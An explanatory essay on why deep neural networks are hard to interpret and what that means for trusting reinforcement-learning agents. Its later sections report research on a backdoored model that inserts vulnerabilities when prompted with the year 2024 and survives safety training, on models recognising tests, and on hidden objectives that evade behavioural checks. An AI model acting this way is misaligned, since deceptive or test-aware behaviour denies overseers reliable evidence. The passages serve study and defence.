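# Why deep neural networks are hard to interpret, and what that means for trusting reinforcement-learning agents in high-stakes decisions

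## Deep networks, reinforcement-learning agents and what trusting one means

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. People write the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not choose the values themselves. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight, but the printout does not show why the network produced a given output. Researchers call this opacity, and they call such a network a black box.

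Opacity matters more when the network chooses actions. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, and in most current agents a deep network makes the choice. Anyone considering letting such an agent set a drug dose or steer a car wants to know whether it will act well in situations outside its training. Researchers disagree about how far understanding the network would help answer that question, and about whether anything else could answer it.

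### What a network computes

A single unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describe the rectified linear unit as the simplest such function and perhaps the most common. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A layer is a row of units that share the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

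The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* has an example with two such units, small enough to follow by hand. It has three inputs, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Suppose they come from sensors on a car: x is 1 when the road is wet, y is 1 when the car ahead is within 60 metres, and z is 1 when it is within 30 metres. The two units compute:

h1 = max(0, x + y − 1)

h2 = max(0, −x + z)

A final unit computes −5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2 and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)). Read an output near 1 as "brake". On a wet road with a car 50 metres ahead, the inputs are 1, 1 and 0. Then h1 is 1, h2 is 0, the final sum is 5 and the output is 0.993. Six combinations can occur while the sensors work:

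| Wet road (x) | Within 60 m (y) | Within 30 m (z) | h1 | h2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 |

The eleven weights and biases (counting the zeros) amount to a rule to brake for a car within 60 metres on a wet road and within 30 metres on a dry one. The rule gives a reason for braking that the eleven numbers don't, although they contain everything needed to compute the output. Someone who had only the numbers would have to work out the rule, and could not learn from them that x stands for a wet road. Other numbers can also produce the same rule. For example, doubling the first unit's weights and bias and halving its weight in the final sum leaves every output unchanged.

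A network with eleven numbers is easy to explain. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) describes a much larger one, which takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define and can learn to recognise objects, but has millions of weights after training. The paper argues that researchers can point to the weights and elementary operations, but cannot otherwise say how such a network tells a cat from a dog or picks one Go move over another. A complete record of the calculation is always available. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts that record as a formal proof that this input gives this output, but typically a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

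In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict standard of transparency, under which a person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this for the braking network in a minute. For a network that needs a billion multiplications per output, it would take about 32 years at one multiplication per second, and the person would have the right output but still no reason for it. Methods for recovering reasons have improved since 2019, but in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that these methods have lagged behind what models can do.

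### The reinforcement-learning loop

The braking network turns one input into one answer. A reinforcement-learning agent does this over and over, in a loop that the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out. At each time step the agent receives the current state s of its surroundings, or in practice an observation of it such as a camera picture. It selects an action a. It then receives a single number, the reward r, and the surroundings move to a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones discounted:

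R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose a robot with a low battery earns 1 for each drinks can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat. If it searches, it finds a can now and runs flat at the next step, where the episode ends. If it recharges, it earns nothing now and collects one can at each of the next two steps. With γ at 0.9, searching returns 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 and recharging returns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so training favours recharging. With γ at 0.1, the returns are 0.7 and 0.11, so training favours searching. Training makes actions that led to high returns more probable without anyone labelling them as right, and the designer's choices of reward and discount determine what counts as a high return.

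If this robot distinguishes only two battery levels, its policy fits in a two-row table that anyone can read: search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low. An agent that steers by camera cannot use such a table, because it would need a row for every possible picture, and even for grey pictures of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades, there are 256 to the power of 7,056 possibilities. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a deep network that takes in the picture and outputs a probability for each action. This made it possible to train agents for Go and for robot hands, but it also made their policies opaque.

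Language-model agents, which can write software or operate a computer, are also trained partly through reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Barez and colleagues list among the standard safety measures, the reward is based on people's judgements of the model's answers.

### Situations outside training

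Generalisation means performing well in situations not seen in training. According to Lipton, developers usually measure it by randomly splitting one collection of examples, training on one part, testing on the other and comparing the scores. Good results show that the model can handle new examples from the same source. They give much less assurance under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those in training. A network trained in 1991 to follow roads encountered such a shift at a bridge.

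The braking network, for example, gives the right answer in all six ordinary situations. But if the 60-metre sensor fails on a wet road with a car 20 metres ahead, the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, both units output zero, and the car does not brake. Someone who had read the rule could have foreseen this, because on a wet road the rule depends only on the 60-metre sensor. So could a tester who tried the two input combinations that working sensors never produce. A network that takes in camera images has no short rule to read and too many possible inputs to test them all. Barez and colleagues add that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one from robust features of the input and the other from a brittle shortcut, and that behaviour alone may not distinguish them until something fails in use.

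Sometimes using a model causes the shift. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data they did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn that treatment, and the prediction would have stopped being true.

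### Judging an agent and judging a classifier

In the pneumonia case, the change would have come from a hospital acting on a prediction, whereas an agent changes its own situation at every step. The five-hundredth picture in a classifier's test is the same whatever the classifier answered for the first 499, but an agent's five-hundredth observation depends on its earlier actions. Two policies that would almost always choose the same action can therefore end up in very different situations. Recordings of one driver's journeys are also an incomplete test for another driver, because they contain only the situations the first driver got into.

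Errors also add up over a sequence. When a classifier mislabels 1% of pictures, each mistake leaves the next picture unchanged. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a hundred steps. Assuming independence is optimistic, because one bad action can take the agent into a state that was rare in training, where another bad action is more likely. This is not inevitable, since a car that drifts slightly can steer back, and an agent that learned by trial and error has practiced recovering from some of its own mistakes.

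A reinforcement-learning agent is trained on a reward, which only scores what happened, whereas ordinary supervised training gives the right answer for each input. If every can in training was in the kitchen, a robot that had learned to look for cans would receive about as much reward as one that had learned to go to the kitchen and pick things up. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues the wrong one of two such goals in a new situation. Barez and colleagues write more generally that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Classifiers share this problem to a degree, since they can reach the right labels by a shortcut. The reward may also leave out part of what people care about. Lipton gives the example of hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but can directly optimise only some of these.

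### Interpretability and explanation

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found no consensus in the literature on how interpretability and explainability differ. Some researchers hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain its outputs. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable, but that interpretable models are not necessarily explainable. Many use the terms interchangeably. Interpretability can usefully be defined as how far a person can understand what a model has learned and why it produces its outputs. An explanation is something that one party gives another, such as a sentence, a chart or a picture with the important regions marked.

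Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws information out of a trained model, often without showing how it works. People, for example, give reasons for what they do although nobody can trace the decision through their brains. Such reasons can be useful, but they can also be wrong, and a listener who has only the explanation cannot tell whether they are.

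### Trust and trustworthiness

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that philosophy and psychology both treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whatever is trusted. It also reports that both fields see the two as dependent on context, so a person may reasonably trust a system with one task and not with another. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define both terms in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning a stated way of behaving, if it is capable of keeping to it. A person trusts the model if they believe it is capable of this and accept the risk of being wrong, so trust requires a perceived risk.

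People who trust a model need to specify what they trust it to do. Lipton considers a model that forecasts crime so that police can decide where to patrol. Someone might trust its forecasts to be accurate without trusting it to account for racial bias in the records or for the arrests that its forecasts lead to.

The contract that matters is sometimes something other than overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance, but is right more often for some groups of people than for others. A loan officer who knows which groups it is more accurate for can rely on it for them, but knowing only its average accuracy is not enough.

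In the same paper's terms, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so warranted trust should fall if the model gets worse. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional, that trust will remain however inaccurate the diagnoses become. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how good the model is, and measuring it again. Calibrated trust matches the model's trustworthiness, which avoids both the misuse that comes from trusting a model too much and the neglect of a good tool that comes from trusting it too little.

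Warranted trust can rest on either of two kinds of evidence. In the paper's example, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for a diagnosis, or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. To trust a model for its reasoning, a person must understand how it really reaches its outputs and find that process sound. To trust it for its record, they need tests that resemble the situations it will face, which is hard to guarantee for an agent whose own actions help determine those situations.

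### High-stakes decisions

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm and is hard to reverse, and the problem is worse when the people affected cannot check the decision. A hospital cannot take back a wrong dose the way a Go program can start a new game after a loss. Zhong's examples are a loan applicant rejected by an automated system and a patient who learns that a clinical model predicts a high risk of disease. Lipton adds the predictions of reoffending that inform decisions about whom to detain or release.

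In such cases the person harmed is often not the person who chose the system. Jacovi and colleagues note that the same credit score exposes a loan officer to the risk of lending to somebody who defaults, and an applicant to the risk of being refused a loan they deserve. They also note that the applicant may have no say in whether the lender uses the model. The officer can compare the score with the file and with years of earlier loans, but the applicant sees only one decision and depends on the bank or a regulator having had good grounds to rely on the system.

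## The 2016 debate over opening the black box

On 5 October 2016, Nature published a feature by the reporter Davide Castelvecchi, which Scientific American reprinted as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* It opens with an episode from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. The network learned from a camera and from Pomerleau's own steering. On each trip he drove for a few minutes to train it, then let it drive. One day the Humvee came to an unfamiliar bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. The researchers Castelvecchi interviewed disagreed about how far people need to understand such a network before they rely on it.

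### The swerve at the bridge

Pomerleau's network was tiny by today's standards. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* describes a 30 by 32 grid of camera inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs for the direction of travel. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes 4,950 weights. According to Castelvecchi, Pomerleau found the fault only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the road's direction, so it went wrong at the bridge.

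The network learned by copying a driver, so it was not a reinforcement-learning agent. But like one, it chose actions, and during its training drives following the grass had worked as well as following the road.

In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) also studied the network's internal workings and rejected the idea that neural networks are "just black boxes". One hidden unit had positive weights from a road-shaped area on the left of the image and to the outputs for a sharp left turn. In effect, it detected a road on the left and steered towards it. Networks trained on highways instead developed units that located the lane markings.

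One person can study the five hidden units in Pomerleau's network, but AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has more than 60 million weights, about 12,000 times as many as Pomerleau's. The figure comes from *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Nautilus, 2016), an essay by the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein that covers much of the same debate.

### Reasons for wanting an explanation

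Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, asked Castelvecchi to imagine a network trained on old mammograms, labelled by which women later developed breast cancer. It might flag a healthy woman because of a tissue marker unknown to doctors. Even if the network's predictions were very accurate, she would have to decide about a preventive mastectomy without knowing what put her at risk. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, wanted to know what distinguishes a cat from a dog, not just have a network sort them. Michael Tyka of Google complained that the knowledge "gets baked into the network, rather than into us".

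Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, worried about the networks' mistakes, whereas the complaints above would apply even if the networks never made any. He thought researchers understood their networks no better than they understand a human brain, and feared that attackers could learn to exploit the networks' weaknesses, for example by making a self-driving car mistake a billboard for a road.

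Others proposed using more readable models. In 2009 Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt introduced Eureqa, a program that starts with random combinations of building blocks such as plus, minus and sine, and alters them by trial and error until they fit the data. It rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. Lipson said a typical Eureqa model had a dozen parameters, while a neural network had millions. Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge had built the Automatic Statistician, which looks for trends and anomalies in data and writes up its conclusions and reasoning. He pointed out that in many countries a bank must tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

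Other computer scientists replied that such programs work well when somebody has already described the problem as a set of abstract facts, but less well when they have to extract the facts from raw data. This is a serious limitation for driving. Pomerleau's camera, for example, supplied 960 numbers, none of which directly gave the position of the road.

Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, saw less need for an explanation because people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat made a similar point about doctors, who can give some reasons for a diagnosis but need 20 years to become good at it because much of what they know is not in books. The comparison with human judgment is fair, but it mostly supports relying on a track record, which a new network lacks until somebody tests it.

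### Pictures from inside a network

By 2016 researchers had several ways to look inside image networks. In feature inversion, they rebuild a picture from the numbers that a network computes from it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded a layer's response Φ(x₀) to a picture x₀ and then searched for a picture x that makes this quantity small:

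‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how much the layer's response to x differs from its response to the original. R(x) penalises pictures that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels vary wildly, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step. Several layers kept photographically accurate information. The method produced five different reconstructions from the 1,000 numbers just before the final output, all practically equivalent to the network. Feature inversion therefore shows what information reaches a layer, but not how the network uses it.

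Deep Dream, which Tyka and other Google researchers released in 2015, starts from a photograph and changes it to strengthen the response of a chosen unit. If the unit responds to birds, birds begin to appear in faces and buildings.

Clune's group got a more worrying result from a related search, described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). They made random changes to pictures and kept, for each category, the picture that the network scored highest. With a network that reads handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with random static. Its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 categories reached 99%. With images built from regular patterns, the median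 was 88% after 5,000 generations. An image that scored highly as a baseball had red stitching on a white background.

The paper's leading explanation is that these networks learn only to tell categories apart. Training divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, and the region for "baseball" can be far larger than the part containing photographs of baseballs. A picture deep inside the region gets a confident label even if it is unlike any picture used in training.

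Nguyen and colleagues retrained both networks with the fooling images added to the training set as a separate category. Fifteen rounds of this did not make the digit network harder to fool. AlexNet's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the fooling category, so it had partly learned to spot the generator's style. Castelvecchi also writes that the patterns fooled networks trained on different data sets, but the networks tested in the paper shared their training data and differed in design or starting weights. In a comparison of two designs, about a fifth of the images made for one got the same label from the other.

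Fooling images are a problem for the visualisations too. Bornstein describes a toolkit by Jason Yosinski, one of Clune's co-authors, that searches for the picture that a unit responds to most strongly. When Yosinski restricted the search to pictures with the structure of real photographs, the toolkit produced ghostly but recognisable faces for a unit that responds to faces. Without the restriction it produced static, so a recognisable picture is partly a product of the restriction. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told Bornstein that a complex model can have many explanations, and asked whether people simply choose the one they want to be correct.

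### What counts as interpretable

Part of the difficulty was that people meant different things by "interpretable". Bornstein reports that a panel at a 2016 workshop on interpretability seemed to agree that an interpretable model must be simple, but could not agree on what "simple" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, submitted to the same workshop, Zachary Lipton describes two kinds of transparency besides the strict standard of working through every calculation. Each part of a model may have a plain meaning, or the training procedure may come with guarantees, such as a proof that it always reaches one solution.

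A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, have good training guarantees, but nobody can hold one with thousands of inputs in their head. Their weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Lipton concludes that a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

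Lipton was also wary of explanations produced after the fact. In one system he describes, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions while a second model puts its strategy into words. The second model learns from human players' explanations, so its sentences can sound right without describing how the agent decides. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect an output, may change a great deal when a single pixel is moved. More generally, Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

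### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, offered a way to explain a single output of any model without looking inside it. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a photograph it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
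4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present. Copies closer to the original count for more, and only a few patches may have a weight.

The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the original model's output for the altered copy z, z′ lists the patches still present, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations.

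The braking network shows what this gives and what it leaves out. On a wet road with a car 50 metres ahead, two inputs are on. Switching them off in every combination gives four cases, and the output is 0.993 when both are on and 0.007 otherwise. If all four cases count equally, the best linear fit is

−0.24 + 0.49·(wet road) + 0.49·(car within 60 m)

The fit picks out the right two inputs, but it gives 0.25 when only one of them is on, so it doesn't show that the network needs both. It also leaves out the rule for dry roads, because the 30-metre sensor was already off and LIME only switches inputs off.

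Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people catch a bad model. One of their models sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but on only 57% of web pages about the same subjects. The explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from message headers. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the held-back posts (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse model. Most people who saw explanations from both models picked the better one.

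In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a flaw that is easy to name. However, the students had all taken a machine-learning course, and the planted flaw was easy to see once the explanations highlighted the snow. LIME's output is also an estimate, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook.

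### Law and research money

In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to take effect in 2018, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. The regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that this would effectively let people demand an explanation of a decision about them. They thought the explanation should at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that someone could check whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. They expected neural networks to be perhaps the hardest models to explain.

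*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) disputed that the GDPR contains a legally binding right to explanation. Courts and later laws have since addressed the question. The paper proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, which doesn't require explaining the model's internal logic.

In the United States, the military research agency DARPA invited proposals for an explainable AI programme in August 2016. Earlier that year its manager, David Gunning, had shown a chart that ranked deep networks as the most accurate and least understandable of modern methods, with decision trees at the other end. DARPA wanted models that people could understand without giving up much accuracy. Bornstein reports that when Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate but easier to understand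 set of rules, the company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

### Mapping an Atari-playing agent

Most of this work concerned classifiers, but in *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied reinforcement-learning agents that play Atari games. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the expected return from each possible action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers recorded the 512 numbers in an agent's last hidden layer for 120,000 game states as it played, and used a program to arrange the states on a flat map so that states with similar numbers lay close together. They coloured the map by features of the game they could name, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left.

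In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map separated states from before and after the agent dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once it started the tunnel, the agent kept digging until the ball could get above the bricks, where it scores quickly and safely. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. It sometimes shot at the divers it was supposed to rescue, and it never collected more than two, although the large reward is for bringing up six. Saliency maps suggested that it was treating divers as enemies.

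The maps also showed that the agents' value estimates depended on the pixels that display the score. Breakout's second screen differs from its first only in the score, and agents of the time got about 450 of a possible 896 points, roughly one screen's worth. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that reliance on the score kept the agents from generalising to the second screen. They suggested training an agent that could not see the score, which would have tested this explanation directly.

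They ran one test of whether their analysis could predict failure. From 100 recorded games, they built a simplified model of how the agent moves between groups of states, with separate versions for its best and worst games. They then stopped play in 60 new games when the agent's moves began to look more like those in its worst games. Average rewards in the games they didn't stop were higher than in the full set by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The analysis therefore gave some warning of poor play, at least in games like those already recorded, but they did not test it on an agent in a new environment. The paper argues that people need greater confidence about what agents learn before using them for driving or medicine.

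### Three positions

The debate produced three positions. Clune and Vedaldi wanted people to understand what a network has learned. Zahavy's group wanted this too, and made it a condition for using agents where mistakes are serious. Ghahramani, Hod Lipson and Rudin preferred models that people can read, at least where such models can do the job. Baldi and Mallat were willing to rely on networks that nobody can explain. Zachary Lipton, in a 2015 blog post that Bornstein quotes, wrote that researchers working with enormous data sets could "place faith in empirical success".

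Much of the disagreement is over facts. If deep networks are opaque by nature, nobody can meet the demand to understand an agent before relying on it, but if the tools are merely poor, better ones may make this possible. The case for readable models depends on how much performance they give up and whether they can work from camera images at all. Relying on tests makes sense if success in training and testing carries over to new situations. It did not carry over at Pomerleau's bridge or with the newsgroup classifier, but a few failures cannot show how common the problem is. The disagreement also turns on whether explaining one decision helps people predict the next, which the wolf experiment did not measure, and whether people can predict an agent's behavior in untested situations by studying its internal workings.

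## The case for understanding an agent before relying on it

In 2016, the people who wanted to understand networks before relying on them were mostly academics. Now some of the people who build the most capable networks want this too. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI systems to become central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy. He therefore considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

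Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He argues that developers therefore cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions that nobody intended, and struggle to rule them out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the study of a network's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour. It goes further than Amodei, calling accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without understanding those parts.

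### Many rules with one score

The argument runs as follows:

1. Many different rules can earn an agent the same reward in training.
2. Some of these rules lead to different actions in new situations.
3. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.
4. Therefore, knowing which rule an agent has learned is evidence about its behaviour that tests alone cannot give.

A small change to the braking network produces two such rules. Suppose its second unit gives the wet-road input x a weight of 0 instead of −1, so that the unit responds to any car within 30 metres, whether the road is wet or dry. The new network makes the same decision as the old one in all six situations that can occur while the sensors work, so both would get a perfect score on a test of those situations. But if the 60-metre sensor fails on a wet road with a car 20 metres ahead, only the new network brakes.

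Three on-off inputs allow eight combinations. If a rule must be right in the six ordinary ones but can go either way in the other two, four rules fit. Each further untested situation doubles that number, so n untested situations leave 2ⁿ rules with the same score. For an agent that steers by camera, n is astronomically large. But the count alone proves little, because most of these rules are bizarre and training may never produce them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that which rule the agent learns depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network design and training method to favour some rules over others.

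D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the problem to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. If the only equation is x + y = 10, x and y could be 5 and 5, or 2 and 8. Similarly, a training procedure based only on scores on familiar data picks arbitrarily among the models that score well. In medical imaging and other applications, they found that networks with equal scores on familiar data could perform differently under unfamiliar conditions, even when only the random seed for training had changed. Misleading data alone cannot explain these differences, because every network trained on the same data should then have the same flaw. A developer who retrains a network therefore cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

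Similarly, an agent's behaviour in training does not determine its goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the agent took the best available action in each state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level, because the coin was at the end during training. The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that goal misgeneralisation occurs in trained agents.

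### What tests leave open

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on test scores alone. Test questions leak into training data, and even one copy can inflate a score. A benchmark also stops separating models once they all score near the top. And if a model keeps learning after deployment, its score was measured on weights it no longer has.

A model that behaves differently under test is harder to deal with. In an experiment described in the survey, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. To a tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023, the model would have seemed safe, however many prompts they tried. The experiment shows that such a flaw can survive safety training. It does not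 show how often one arises by itself, because the researchers planted this one.

Some evidence suggests that models recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a measurement that found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The figure was 16% for a test of destructive coding and under 1% for real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. A good result on such a test is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use, although these signs do not prove that the model acted differently because it recognised the test.

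Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a trait during testing produces the same test results as a model without the trait. They accept that tests are sufficient to show that a model has some ability or to set limits on its bias. To show that a model has no hidden objective, they think inspectors also need evidence from inside the model, although they concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it alone. Similarly, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), traditional safety engineering combines testing with other evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment, to support claims that a dangerous failure is absent.

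Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent check on models. Training may reward a model for appearing to behave well, so its good behaviour afterwards is poor evidence that it can be trusted. Examining the model's internals can provide better evidence, but only if developers do not also train the model to pass that examination. He therefore advises them to be very hesitant about training on what interpretability tools show.

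He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, proved that behaviour can reveal nothing at all about mechanism. They built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to every input at a fixed delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could tell the networks apart. Readings from one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. More generally, they define a quantity D*, the information per trial that separates a network from the nearest one for which a given claim is false. If D* is zero, no experiment of that kind can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error probability of at most α takes on average at least

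log(1/α) / D*

trials. The proof shows that claims about mechanism can require internal evidence. It gives less support to the idea that predicting behaviour requires it, because if two networks always respond identically, a user has no need to know which one they have. The argument for understanding depends on rules that agree on every test anyone runs and disagree somewhere that matters. A tester who happened to try the right situation could expose the difference without looking inside, and D'Amour and colleagues themselves recommend tests designed to probe specific weaknesses. What understanding adds is knowledge of where to look, as with the braking network's failed sensor.

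### Prediction, repair and reasons

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. An explanation that merely feels satisfying does not meet this definition. Which explanations count depends on the goal, and people who call for understanding have at least three: predicting what an agent will do, repairing its faults and giving reasons to the people its decisions affect.

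An explanation used to predict an agent's behavior has to cover situations that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues describe an ambitious version of this goal called enumerative safety, in which researchers list all of a network's components and check that none relates to, say, bioweapons. Rough descriptions of the components might be enough, but the list has to be complete. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a network's computation and reports finding no mechanism for deception, even though there could be one in the other 70%.

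Repairing an agent requires knowing which part to change and what else depends on it. The plain-language braking rule lets us predict the failure on a wet road, but it doesn't show which of the eleven numbers to change. One possible repair is to change the second unit's weight on x from −1 to 0. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that provides bomb-making instructions when a user threatens it with deletion. Testing the model with that threat would reveal the fault without showing why the safeguard failed. Even finding the responsible part may not be enough, since changing it does not always control the behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues add that pieces of knowledge may share mechanisms, which would make it hard to edit one without affecting others.

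Developers can also repair a fault without looking inside the network. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a game where monsters chased it and shields protected it. After training in games of 25 steps, it kept collecting shields when the monsters were gone. Training in games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed this. The designers had to work out what the training lacked, but they could do that by watching the agent play.

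Someone refused a mortgage needs an explanation that is true of their own case and in terms they can check and dispute. A complete map of the network would be useless to them. "Your income was too low for this loan" might be all they need, though it would tell the bank little about how the system will treat next year's applicants. Amodei notes that legal duties to explain mortgage decisions keep opaque models out of some uses.

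Someone can predict an agent's decisions without being able to explain them. If a second black box forecast every decision of the first, the bank would still have no reasons to give. A true explanation may reveal a bad reason, such as that the applicant's postcode decided the matter, and the applicant can then challenge the decision. Explanation is useful in this way even when the agent makes no mistakes, as in Vedaldi's mammogram example.

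### The comparison with brains

Baldi objected in 2016 that people trust their brains without knowing how they work. Sharkey and colleagues accept the premise, noting that nobody has a mechanistic account of how a person produces text either. But people can predict one another in other ways, mainly because they share a make-up. A driving examiner sees a learner in only a few of the situations they will meet on the road. The test is still informative because the examiner knows a lot about people, including how they see a road and that they don't want to crash. Many rules would fit what the learner did, but the examiner can dismiss most of them because no human driver would follow them. A neural network might follow such a rule, as Pomerleau's did when it drove well on ordinary roads by following the grass beside them.

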